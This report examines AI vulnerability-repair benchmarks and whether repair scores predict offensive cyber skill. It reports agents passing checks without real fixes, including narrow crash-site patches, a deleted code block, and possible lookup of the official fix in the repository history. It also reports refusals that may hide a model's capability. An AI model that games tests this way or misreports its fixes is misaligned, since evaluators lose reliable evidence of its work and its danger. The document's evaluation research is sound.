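The flaws in SEC-bench and the patches that fixed them are public. To find out whether agents were reproducing those patches, Shen and colleagues devised a similarity score called DiffBLEU. It compares the code that two patches add and remove, and the structure of the code around the changes, but ignores differences in comments and the wording of error messages. They counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75 out of 1. To check this cut-off, they had three researchers label patches for 100 flaws by hand. The cut-off flagged no patch wrongly, and only about 1% of the patches it cleared were close matches.

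On SEC-bench, the share of patches above the cut-off was 22.0% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 24.3% for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 27.7% for Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) with Claude Opus 4.8. The average was about 25%, compared with 11% when the same three models got only the vulnerable piece of code and had no tools.

A close match doesn't prove that a model remembered the patch. Fixing many of these flaws takes little more than a check that a number is within bounds, so two good programmers might well write almost the same line. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot inspect the training data and do not claim to have identified memorised text.

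They suggest that agents match the historical patches more often because seeing more of the surrounding code helps the model recall them. Another possible explanation is that agents can test their work, so more of their patches are probably correct, and correct patches tend to look alike. Agents may also be able to look up the answer. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, found that SEC-bench leaves each project's full version history in the container, where an agent can find the later change that fixed the flaw.

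An agent that remembers a fix might have been able to work it out anyway, so subtracting 25 points from the 97.3% would be wrong. Lee and colleagues had tested whether memory affected scores by comparing results on 15 flaws from before two models' training cut-offs with results on 15 from after. They found no significant difference, but with so few tasks they could have missed quite a large one.

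### Stopping the crash without fixing the flaw

Shen and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a flaw in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. The mruby compiler translates a program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine then carries them out.

When a Ruby program calls a function, it passes the function values known as arguments. The compiler should pass up to 14 arguments one by one, but pack 15 or more into a list and pass the list. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to decide whether to look for separate arguments or a list.

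In one unusual case, the compiler compared the number of arguments with the wrong limit and did not pack 15 of them into a list. The virtual machine then treated the first argument as the location of a list and read memory it should not have accessed.

mruby's developers fixed the limit in the compiler. The agent left the compiler alone and added a check to the virtual machine, at the place where the crash happened, so that it would make sure the first argument was a list before reading it as one. The PoC no longer caused a crash, which is all that SEC-bench requires.

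The compiler still left the arguments unpacked. Other parts of the virtual machine read arguments in the same way but lacked the new check, so a slightly different Ruby program could still cause the same bad read. If the first argument was already a list, it passed the check, and the virtual machine used the contents of that list in place of all 15 arguments. The program then carried on with the wrong values and no sign of an error.

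The stack trace may have misled the agent, since it listed functions in the virtual machine and none in the compiler. This seems to be common across SEC-bench, where 81% of Codex's patches changed a function in the stack trace. In the 92 tasks where the developers had made their fix elsewhere, 64% of the patches changed a function in the trace and still passed.

### Stricter checks in PatchBench

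Shen and colleagues then built PatchBench, their own benchmark of 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. They chose only flaws that the developers had fixed outside the functions in the stack trace. To make memorised patches useless, they moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the code around it, for example by renaming variables and restructuring loops. The share of patches that closely matched the reference fix dropped to between 0% and 1.4%.

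They also inspected every reference fix by hand, because the historical record is not always right. The recorded fix for one flaw in the graphics library Skia only changed how the testing tool interpreted its input, so the PoC stopped working but the flaw remained.

To mark the patches, the researchers used fuzzing, which means generating large numbers of inputs automatically and running the program on them. They fuzzed each vulnerable program for 20 minutes and sorted the inputs into those that triggered the flaw and those that were harmless. One of their two fuzzing methods started from the original PoC and typically found 33 further inputs that triggered the same flaw. A patch had to pass two sets of checks:

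- **Security:** none of the crashing inputs may cause a sanitizer error any more.
- **Normal behaviour:** harmless inputs must not cause new memory errors, and must give the same output as they do in a correctly repaired copy of the program. The program must also pass every one of the project's unit tests that the repaired copy passes.

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents. Three of them, Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck, were the top finishers in the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for systems that find and repair flaws automatically.

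| Agent | Original PoC only | All crashing inputs | Normal behaviour | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
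| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 60.6% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

The top three agents stopped the original PoC in over 97% of tasks. Their scores fell to 75–82% when the extra crashing inputs were included, and to a little over half when the checks on normal behaviour were added. Across all 11 agents, the average success rate was 83.1% with the original PoC alone and 45.3% with all the checks, so the simpler marking inflated the results by a factor of 1.83. Sixty-seven tasks remained unsolved by any agent, and a larger budget made little difference.

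Shen and colleagues also read the failed patches. Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the PoC but failed later validation, and 41 of these patches were narrow checks near the crash, much like the one in mruby. Some other patches damaged the program. In nDPI, a library for analysing network traffic, Buttercup prevented a memory error by deleting the whole block of code that extracted information about encrypted connections.

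The figure of 1.83 can't be used to correct other scores, because the inflation varies from about 1.6 for RoboDuck to almost 2.3 for OpenHands with GPT-5, which ranked fourth on the original PoC but eighth once every check counted. PatchBench also consists entirely of flaws that developers fixed somewhere other than where the program crashed, and a single PoC is most likely to miss a bad patch for flaws of this kind. Fewer than a third of the SEC-bench tasks are like this, so the inflation there is probably smaller.

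It is unlikely to be negligible, though. Le and colleagues tested agents on 112 past flaws in C, C++, Go and Rust programs, without selecting for distance from the crash. They checked each patch against the PoC and against the tests the developers had added when they fixed the flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the PoC in 90.2% of cases but passed the developers' tests in only 60.7%, and about a third of the patches that stopped the PoC failed those tests. The much older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 77.7% and 43.8%, so the gap between the two measures shrank only from 34 points to 29.5.

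The projects' older tests, written before the fix, were of little help. Opus 4.7's patches passed them 94.6% of the time, so a benchmark that adds only those tests to the PoC may look considerably more rigorous than it is.

PatchBench's own checks also pass some incomplete fixes. Shen and colleagues reviewed the Codex patches that had passed every check and found that 7.1% left the underlying flaw partly unfixed. Excluding those patches would lower Codex's score from 59.2% to about 55%.

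### What a 50% trigger would have done

Suppose a developer had set a trigger at 50% on PatchBench. Ten of the eleven agents would have set it off if the benchmark had checked only the original PoC, nine if it had checked all the crashing inputs, and only three if it had run every check.

Shen and colleagues recalculated each agent's score without one check, the comparison of outputs, leaving everything else unchanged. Scores would have been 8.1 points higher on average, and eight agents would have reached 50% instead of three.

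A framework that sets a percentage threshold therefore also needs to specify the checks a repair must pass. Otherwise, a company could bring a model's score back below the threshold by making the grading stricter, and could truthfully describe the change as an improvement to the benchmark.

Stricter marking is clearly better for anyone deciding whether to trust an agent's patches, but it may not make a better trigger. An agent that blocks a crash but breaks another feature has still traced the flaw to some extent, and an attacker may not care about the feature. Since missing a danger is worse than a false alarm, a developer could reasonably count such partial successes. But the PoC-only score, which counts them, is already close to saturation. Four of the agents scored between 96.2% and 98.1% on it, although their scores with all the checks ranged from 42.3% to 59.2%.

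Success on the PoC alone also supports a weaker lower bound than it seems to, because it shows only that the agent can stop a particular crash. A developer who reports it as the ability to repair vulnerabilities overstates the result.

Chance can also matter when a score is close to the trigger. Lee and colleagues ran SWE-agent with OpenAI's o3-mini five times on the same 80 tasks and got an average score of 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.9%. If that standard deviation is in percentage points, an agent with a true average of 45% could occasionally score above 50%, and one with a true average of 55% could score below it.

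### When good repairs fail

Marking can also reject a valid repair, which is the more dangerous mistake if a company treats a low score as evidence of safety.

Some of PatchEval's original security tests could fail a patch that fixed the vulnerability in a different way from the official fix. These tests came from the software projects' own test suites and were "tied too closely to particular patch implementations", according to the benchmark's project page, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026). PatchEval's makers released a corrected version in July 2026. Its new tests are meant to check whether the flaw is still exploitable, however the agent repaired it.

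On the corrected version, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 193 of the 230 flaws, or 83.9%, compared with 53 for the best single-attempt result in the original paper. No model appears in both sets of results, so they don't show how much of the increase is due to the correction and how much to better models. The benchmark's developers also made some tests stricter, and they warn that an official fix may now fail the test for the flaw it repairs. The original version may therefore have been too harsh on some patches and too lenient on others. No agent given a single attempt in the 2025 paper would have reached a 50% threshold, and faulty tests may have been part of the reason.

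Le and colleagues describe a more mundane failure involving Fiber, a framework for building websites in Go. Claude Code repaired the flaw correctly and then updated one of the project's test files to cover the new behaviour, as a careful programmer would. The developers' own fix had changed the same file. When the marking program tried to insert the developers' version, the two sets of edits conflicted, and the benchmark recorded a failed repair.

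Such clashes affected as many as 32% of the cases in one full run. To prevent them, Le and colleagues now restore the relevant test files to their original state before adding the developers' tests. They report that SWE-bench, the benchmark behind Anthropic's 2025 checkpoint, inserts its tests in much the same way but does not handle such clashes.

Comparing a patched program with a reference copy can also cause false failures. AutoPatchBench, which Meta (2025) built from 136 flaws found by fuzzing, compares the values inside individual functions. Shen and colleagues point out that two programs can behave identically from the outside and still differ in these values, so the comparison may reject good patches. PatchBench compares only the final output. Its makers reviewed all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that every one was wrong. This is reassuring, although the review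 covered only one agent.

Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) scores agents on finding crashes and repairing flaws. It checks repairs against the maintainers' own fix on hidden inputs. After tightening its grading program, Vals AI kept only the 56 repair tasks it could grade reliably and warned that new scores are not directly comparable with old ones.

Vals AI also counts a refusal to attempt a task as a failure, and some models refuse if a request looks like hacking. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 41% overall, too low to set off a 50% trigger, although OpenAI could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. GPT-6 Luna, which cost 13 cents per test, scored 76%. Refusals are the most likely explanation for the gap, since Astra spent only about four minutes on the average test and Luna spent almost 16.

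## Whether skill at repair predicts skill at attack

A repair score, even one graded without error, can be evidence about a cyber threshold only if skill at repairing flaws correlates with skill at finding and exploiting them. Several studies have tested the same agents on more than one of these skills, with mixed results.

### The case for a shared skill

To repair a flaw properly, an agent has to work out where the program goes wrong and what kind of input triggers the error. An attacker needs the same diagnosis. In the mruby case, an agent that noticed the compiler's wrong limit would have known both what to fix and which Ruby programs would cause the bad read.

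*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) says that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities resembles software development, which AI agents already do well. If that is right, repair scores and attack skill both depend largely on a model's coding ability and should improve together.

A published patch can also help attackers directly, because the changed lines show where the old version was vulnerable. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws, reports that attackers routinely study patches to target systems that have not installed them. At the benchmark's easiest level, the agent receives the official patch and must write a proof of concept (PoC) for the unpatched program.

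Repair is therefore dual-use, meaning that the same ability can serve defenders and attackers. This is a good reason to look more closely at a model whose repair score has jumped, but a weaker reason to restrict it, because restrictions also hinder defenders.

### What a repair task leaves out

Repair benchmarks usually tell the agent what is wrong. On the repair half of CyberBench, Vals AI provides a PoC and the crash report. On the other half, the agent has to produce a PoC itself, and gets the source code and the program but no description of the flaw and no input that triggers it. In other words, the agent starts the repair task with the very thing it must discover in the other task. (CyberBench's headline score combines the two halves, so it can't show whether a model is better at one of them.)

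To trigger a known flaw, an input has to steer the program from its starting point to the faulty code. Wang and colleagues argue that this takes an understanding of the whole codebase, whereas fixing an ordinary bug often takes only a local change. In their tests, models that other researchers had trained specially for software engineering reproduced at most 2% of the flaws, while the best general models reproduced about 20%. Scores have since risen sharply. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* reports 83.1% for Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, and says that several companies have since claimed more than 90%. But the early results show that training a model to fix bugs need not make it good at triggering them.

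Turning a crash into a working attack is a further job, and the 898 tasks in *ExploitGym* (2026) are devoted to it.

A low repair score doesn't show that a model can't attack, because repairing takes skills that attacking doesn't. The defender has to keep the program working and close every route to the flaw, while the attacker needs only one. This is also why, as *CWE-bench* (2026) notes, offensive benchmarks don't show whether agents can remove weaknesses.

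In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) set agents against each other in repeated rounds. The attacker could read the defender's patch before responding, and it won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. This result somewhat overstates the attackers' skill, because a patch that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker. Still, a model could plausibly be good at attack but poor at repair.

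### BountyBench: the best repairer was the worst attacker

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, tested both skills on the same flaws. Their benchmark covers 25 real software systems and 40 bug bounties, which are rewards that organisations pay to outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. The rewards ranged from $10 to $30,485. Each bounty gives rise to three tasks, for 120 in total:

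- **Detect:** the agent gets the code and a running copy of the system, with no hint about what is wrong, and must find a flaw and write an exploit for it.
- **Exploit:** the agent gets the details of a particular flaw and must write an exploit that has a specified effect.
- **Patch:** the agent gets the details of the flaw and must change the code so that the researchers' own exploit fails and the system still passes its other tests.

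One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers. Any user could delete a project belonging to another organisation, because the code didn't check whether the user had permission. A successful patch added one condition to the line that deletes projects, while a successful exploit logged in as one user and deleted the other user's project. An agent that understands a flaw this simple can either patch it or exploit it.

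The results for all 40 flaws look quite different. Zhang and colleagues gave eight agents up to three attempts at each task. Five used a basic harness the team had built, and the other three were commercial coding tools.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
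| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom, o3-high | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

Codex CLI with o4-mini tied for first at patching and came last at exploiting. The best exploiter, the custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was fourth at patching. If a developer had set a threshold of 75% on the Patch tasks, the weakest of the eight agents at exploiting would have reached it, but the strongest would not have.

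Much of the gap between patching and exploit scores comes from the harness. With o3-high, moving from the custom harness to Codex CLI raised the patching score from 35% to 90% but the exploit score only from 37.5% to 47.5%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the commercial tool patched more flaws than the custom agent and exploited fewer, but the custom agent also used the model's extended thinking mode, so the harness wasn't the only difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial tools' features for reading and editing files help with patches but not necessarily with exploits. Refusals may also have lowered some scores, since Codex CLI with o4-mini refused 11.2% of the time.

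A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The coefficient for patching and exploiting is only 0.12 across all eight agents, but 0.80 among the five that shared the custom harness. So skill at repair may predict skill at attack fairly well when the harness stays the same, but five agents are too few to rule out a coincidence.

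The Detect scores were far lower than the Exploit or Patch scores. Codex CLI with o3-high patched 36 of the 40 flaws when it was given their details, but found five without them.

### Repairing a flaw and finding one

In 2025, Lee and colleagues got a similar result on SEC-bench. The best success rate for writing a PoC was 18.0%, about half the 34.0% for patching, even though the agents had a description of the flaw and a crash report for both tasks. They attribute the difference to precision, because many of these flaws respond only to an input that is correct to the byte, and models trained mostly on text had little practice producing such inputs.

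Agents have improved much since then, and *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem et al., 2026) provides a newer and larger comparison. In its repair setting, the agent gets a PoC and a crash log. In its end-to-end setting, the agent gets only the code and the means to compile it, and must find a flaw, write an input that triggers it, and then fix the flaw. The last column below gives the share of tasks in which the agent completed the first two of these steps. Every agent had 90 minutes and $10 per task.

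| Agent | Tasks | Repaired a known flaw | Found and triggered a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 615 | 82.3% | 24.9% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Pro | 615 | 77.6% | 29.6% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 615 | 77.4% | 18.1% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.5 | 615 | 68.9% | 9.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex | 615 | 58.5% | 30.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 920 | 87.1% | 67.9% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 920 | 84.1% | 39.7% |
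| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 920 | 83.0% | 47.4% |

In the first group, GPT-5.2-Codex was the worst at repairing flaws and the best at finding them. Opus 4.5 might have overtaken it at finding flaws with a higher spending limit, since more than half of Opus's runs hit the $10 limit. The three models in the second group were only about four points apart on repair, but their discovery scores were spread over 28 points, so a developer who looked only at repair would have thought them nearly equal.

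An agent could succeed at discovery by finding any flaw, not just the one Shi and colleagues had in mind, and many found a different one. This makes the task easier but also more realistic, since attackers rarely care which flaw gives them access. Triggering a crash is still far from a complete attack, so the last column measures discovery more than attack as a whole.

*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most specific test of locating flaws. It draws on 184 published security advisories for 23 popular open-source projects. Agents had to trace each flaw through the whole codebase, identifying where outside input enters the program and where it does damage, both to within five lines, and listing the steps between them.

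The best agent, OpenHands with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded on seven of the 31 hardest advisories (22.58%). An advisory could involve several separate routes to the flaw, and an agent had to find only one. The agents also got each advisory's title and description, but they could only read the code, not run it, and had no crash report.

The 22.58% result doesn't set a limit on what AI can find. Ji and colleagues tested only models whose weights are public, which excludes the leading ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their marking was also strict, and gave no credit to an agent that understood a flaw but named a line ten lines away. VulnGym includes no repair or attack tasks, so it can't show directly how those skills are related. It does show how hard it can be to find a flaw without a stack trace, a step that most repair benchmarks skip. MiniMax-M3, for example, scored 65% on CyberBench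 but no more than 16.13% on VulnGym's hard cases, although the two benchmarks use different flaws and different marking.

### Models that attack better than they repair

The commercial tools in BountyBench and the agents in CyberGym-E2E did better at repair than at the offensive tasks, but more recent results show that this isn't always so. A developer therefore can't assume that a repair score is even a rough ceiling on attack skill.

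Heldt and colleagues tested three systems on attacking and repairing the same 209 publicly known memory flaws, with the same crash information for both tasks. An attack counted as successful if it reproduced the visible effects of the flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 167 attacks and 120 repairs. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at more repairs (175) than attacks (161), but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

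GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex differed by only three repairs but by 40 attacks. Opus 4.7 made 55 fewer repairs than GPT-5.3-Codex but carried out six more attacks. The type of flaw also mattered. On 20 flaws in which a program uses memory it has already released, Opus 4.7 succeeded at every attack but only 11 repairs.

The gaps were even wider on software with flaws that had no published fix. Heldt and colleagues ran seven systems in five such environments and scored them from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average repair score, 0.217, but their attack scores were 0.600 and 0.044, respectively. Qwen3.8 Max scored zero for repair and 0.533 for attack.

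Qwen's result is the clearest counterexample to the assumption behind a rule-out, that any good attacker must also be a decent repairer. But the sample was small, with at most ten pairs of scores per system. The researchers also chose software they knew well and used different standards of success for the two roles. The direction of the gap varied with the software, with repair scores higher in two of the five environments and attack scores higher in the other three. Repair scores were also higher in both of the team's separate environments for cryptography flaws.

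The same thing happened with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents detect, patch and exploit flaws in these contracts. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws and fixed 41.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI thinks agents do best at exploiting because they have a clear goal, which is to keep trying until the money is gone. A repairer has to remove a subtle flaw without changing anything else the contract does.

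The best patching score on EVMbench was 41.5%, so a 50% trigger on those tasks would not have flagged any model tested, including GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High as a precaution. The patching and exploitation scores are not strictly paired. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* lists 45 flaws for patching but only 24 for exploitation.

Attacking a contract also takes more than one skill. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) collected 22 real thefts from smart contracts that took place after the release of every model they tested. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but when five agents tried to carry out complete, profitable attacks on copies of the contracts, all 110 combinations of agent and incident failed. One version of Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked fourth of 26 configurations at detection on the original EVMbench tasks, but tenth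 of 15 at exploitation. The study did not test patching, but if detection is a poor guide to exploitation, there is little reason to expect repair to be a much better one.

### Correlation is not an exchange rate

Repair and attack scores have risen together over time. In CyberGym-E2E, repair scores rose from 59–82% in the older group of models to 83–87% in the newer group, and discovery scores rose from 9–30% to 40–68%. The change of tasks could explain part of the increase, but newer models are better at nearly everything involving code.

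A developer who wants to set a numerical threshold needs a given repair score to always correspond to about the same level of attack skill, and a correlation doesn't guarantee that. In the older SEC-bench results, Lee and colleagues tried three models in three harnesses on 80 flaws, and the correlation between patching and PoC scores works out at a high 0.84. Yet Aider, a coding harness, repaired 16 flaws with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and produced one PoC, while OpenHands with o3-mini repaired ten and produced four. Luck partly explains counts this small, but the larger CyberGym-E2E has the same problem. Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 all repaired between 82% and 85% of known flaws, but their discovery scores were 25%, 47% and 40%.

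The rate can change even for a single model. When Shi and colleagues removed the $10 limit for Opus 4.6, its repair score rose only from 84.1% to 85.8%, while its discovery score rose from 39.7% to 66.3%. The repair score had little room left to rise, so it gave almost no indication of how much the extra money had helped.

A loose correlation could still be enough for a trigger, since if repair has improved sharply, attack skill has probably improved too. Even then, a trigger based on repair alone would miss models like the custom Claude agent in BountyBench, so it makes more sense as an additional trigger than as the only one.

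Ruling out a dangerous capability requires a much stricter relationship between the two skills. The developer would have to know the most that a model with a given repair score could do as an attacker, and a few exceptions would make that limit unreliable. BountyBench, SEC-bench, CyberGym-E2E and the experiments by Heldt and colleagues cover about two dozen models between them, and none compared more than seven models on the same tasks. The researchers generally chose models because they were new or strong, not because anyone had established that they were above or below a capability threshold. These results therefore don't yet show what repair score a dangerous model would get.

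## Tools, hints and the test environment

A repair score depends on the harness as well as the model. On LiveCVEBench, Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 42.33% of the flaws when run in one harness and 27.78% when run in another, with the same flaws and marking. What the agent knows about a flaw at the start and what it is allowed to do during the test can affect the score at least as much as the harness.

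### The same model in different harnesses

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Factory*, built LiveCVEBench from 190 entries in the public CVE catalogue, covering programs in 14 languages. A repair has to pass one test that tries to trigger the flaw and another that checks the program's normal functions. The team ran ten models, six of them in three or more harnesses:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Mini-SWE-Agent | OpenHands | Claude Code |
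|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.3% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.1% | 34.4% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.6% | 27.5% | 14.8% | – |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.4% | 20.1% | 16.9% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 23.3% | 24.3% | 18.5% | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 21.2% | 20.1% | 12.7% | – |

Gemini 3 Pro scored half as high in OpenHands as in Terminus-2, and its rank fell from third of six to fifth. Its Terminus-2 score was also higher than Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code. If a developer had set a trigger at 35%, Opus 4.5 would have reached it in only two of the four harnesses. A framework that sets a percentage as a trigger therefore has to specify the harness as well.

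Both Claude models did worst in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes, so a developer can't assume that its own tool gets the best performance from its own model. Luo and colleagues attribute this result to the standing instructions that each harness gives the model. Mini-SWE-Agent's instructions, unlike Claude Code's, require the model to run tests on its fix. Without that requirement, models tended to overrate their fixes and stop too early. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that one missing instruction accounts for much of a 13-point gap, but the harnesses differ in other ways too.

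*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows much smaller harness effects. The team had AI agents write 353 small software projects and plant several flaws in each. The agent under test has to find and fix every flaw in a project. The team ran nine models in two harnesses, Terminus-2 and Mini-SWE-Agent, and no combination fully repaired more than 30% of the projects. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came first in both harnesses, with 28.33% and 26.91%, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second in both.

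On LiveCVEBench, Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Terminus-2 and Mini-SWE-Agent but badly in two other harnesses. SecProbe didn't include those two, so its results don't show that harnesses hardly matter.

The top model on SecProbe depends on the scoring method. The marking program gives each repair up to 100 points, and the pass rate counts only repairs that score 100. Kimi K3 had the highest average points in both harnesses, with 76.43 and 75.07. Average points are an unreliable basis for a threshold, though, because the projects average 44.5 points before any repairs. A threshold of 50 average points would have been triggered by all 18 combinations of model and harness, even though none of them reached a 50% pass rate.

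### What the agent knows at the start

Repair benchmarks differ widely in how much information they give the agent. *CWE-bench* compares several of them, listed below roughly from most help to least.

| Benchmark | What the agent gets besides the code |
|---|---|
| PatchBench | A PoC and a crash report |
| PatchEval | A written description of the flaw |
| LiveCVEBench | A bug report, worded as if a user had written it |
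| CWE-bench | A description of the system and its threat model |
| SecProbe | A specification of the software |
| CyberGym-E2E, end-to-end setting | Nothing |

These labels can hide how much help an agent gets. LiveCVEBench's bug reports are meant to make the agent work from vague symptoms. But in the example that Luo and colleagues print, the supposed user names the faulty file and function, explains what the code fails to check, and says what the fix should do, which leaves the agent little to diagnose.

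Agents may also know a program from their training. Nearly every model did worse on the LiveCVEBench flaws that became public after the model's release. Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to unfamiliar code, and less to the lack of memorised patches. Qwen3-Coder, for example, made its first successful edit after an average of 6.4 steps for the older flaws and 10.3 for the newer ones.

Across benchmarks, agents given less help do not always score lower. The best agent on PatchBench, which had a PoC and a crash report, passed 59.2% of the tasks, while the best on CWE-bench passed 67.1% without either. The benchmarks differ in their flaws, models and strictness of marking, so comparing the two figures shows very little about how much a PoC helps. Measuring that requires a comparison on the same flaws, like the one in BountyBench, where agents patched far more flaws with the details than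 they found without them.

### CWE-bench: finding the flaw first

CWE-bench comes close to the work of a real security auditor. Its makers planted new flaws in open-source projects to create 250 tasks covering 185 types of weakness in eight programming languages. The agent gets an hour, the project, and a threat model describing the attacks the system needs to withstand. It isn't told what the weakness is, where it is, or how many places need fixing. The repair counts if the makers' exploits no longer work and the project still passes its tests of normal behaviour.

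Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score for a single attempt, 67.1%, followed by Muse Wonder with 66.1%, Gemini 4 Argon with 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra with 64.2%. The other seven models scored between 42.0% and 57.6%. Claude Opus 5.5's score rises to 79.2% if one success in four attempts is enough.

A high score here is a better reason for concern than a high score on PatchBench, because the agent has shown it can find a flaw as well as remove one. OpenAI's High threshold explicitly mentions discovering vulnerabilities. The score still somewhat overstates the agent's ability to find flaws, since an agent asked to audit a project can guess that there is something to find.

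Differences in harness make the ranking of the top models on *CWE-bench* less informative. Each model ran in only one harness: Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, Astra in Codex, Gemini in Antigravity, and the other eight in OpenCode. *CWE-bench* acknowledges that its scores "reflect the model and its harness together". The top four models scored within three points of each other, and changing the harness on LiveCVEBench changed scores by up to 15 points.

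GLM-5.3's results show how poorly percentages carry over from one benchmark to another. It ranked first on SecProbe with 28.33% and last of the eleven models on CWE-bench with 42.0%. Neither benchmark gives the agent a diagnosis. GLM-5.3 ranked lower on CWE-bench because that benchmark tested newer models. Its percentage was higher there because the tasks, marking and harness were different.

CWE-bench also shows the limits of testing one model at a time. Over four attempts per task, the best single agent repaired 198 of the 250 projects at least once, while the three leading agents between them repaired 226. An attacker with access to several models could combine them in the same way, and no single model's score would show what they could achieve together.

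### Evidence the agent gathers for itself

A harness can also help an agent work out information that the benchmark does not provide. *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the job among several agents running on the same model and requires them to collect evidence before any of them writes a patch.

1. **Investigation.** One agent checks whether an attacker's input can reach the suspected flaw. Another tries to reproduce the flaw, and a third works out which inputs the repaired program must block and which it must still accept.
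2. **Review of the evidence.** A further agent checks that the findings all describe the same flaw, partly by running the tests again. It may not treat agreement between agents as evidence, or confirm a claim that rests only on the original report. If something doesn't fit, it sends the question back.
3. **Repair.** Other agents plan and write the patch from the agreed account of the flaw. The last reviewer sees the patch and the test results but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it.

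The team compared this arrangement with two ordinary harnesses, Codex and OpenCode. These are the results on SEC-bench:

| Model | Codex | OpenCode | EviRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 73.0% | 90.0% | 96.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.0% | 77.3% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.7% | 82.7% | 89.0% |

Qwen3.8-27B was the smallest of the three models, but when run in EviRepair it outperformed GLM-5.2 run in either of the ordinary harnesses, OpenCode and Codex. EviRepair's gains were smaller on PatchEval, where agents start with only a written description. There it averaged 79.1% across the three models, compared with 71.9% for OpenCode and 70.0% for Codex.

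Better evidence explains only part of EviRepair's gain. GLM-5.2's score on PatchEval fell from 73.0% to 69.1% when Shi and colleagues replaced the team of investigators with a single agent, and to 60.9% when they used a single agent for the whole job. So dividing the work in the repair stage matters too. EviRepair also makes more calls to the model, which is a form of extra effort. The SEC-bench scores also overstate success, because that benchmark accepts any patch that stops the crash.

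Even so, the results are a problem for anyone who wants to use a benchmark score as an upper bound. Suppose a developer had set a trigger at 75% on SEC-bench and tested GLM-5.2 in Codex. The model would have scored a seemingly comfortable 13 points below the trigger, but in EviRepair it would have scored 19 points above it.

The developer could not have avoided this by choosing the better of the two ordinary harnesses in advance, because neither was better on every benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored higher with OpenCode on SEC-bench, but on PatchEval it scored 67.4% with Codex and 60.9% with OpenCode. Running several harnesses and reporting the best result would help, but someone may still build a better harness later.

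### Why testers switch off the network

EviRepair disabled network access during the repairs so that no agent could look up the official fix. CWE-bench lets agents connect only to the service that runs the model.

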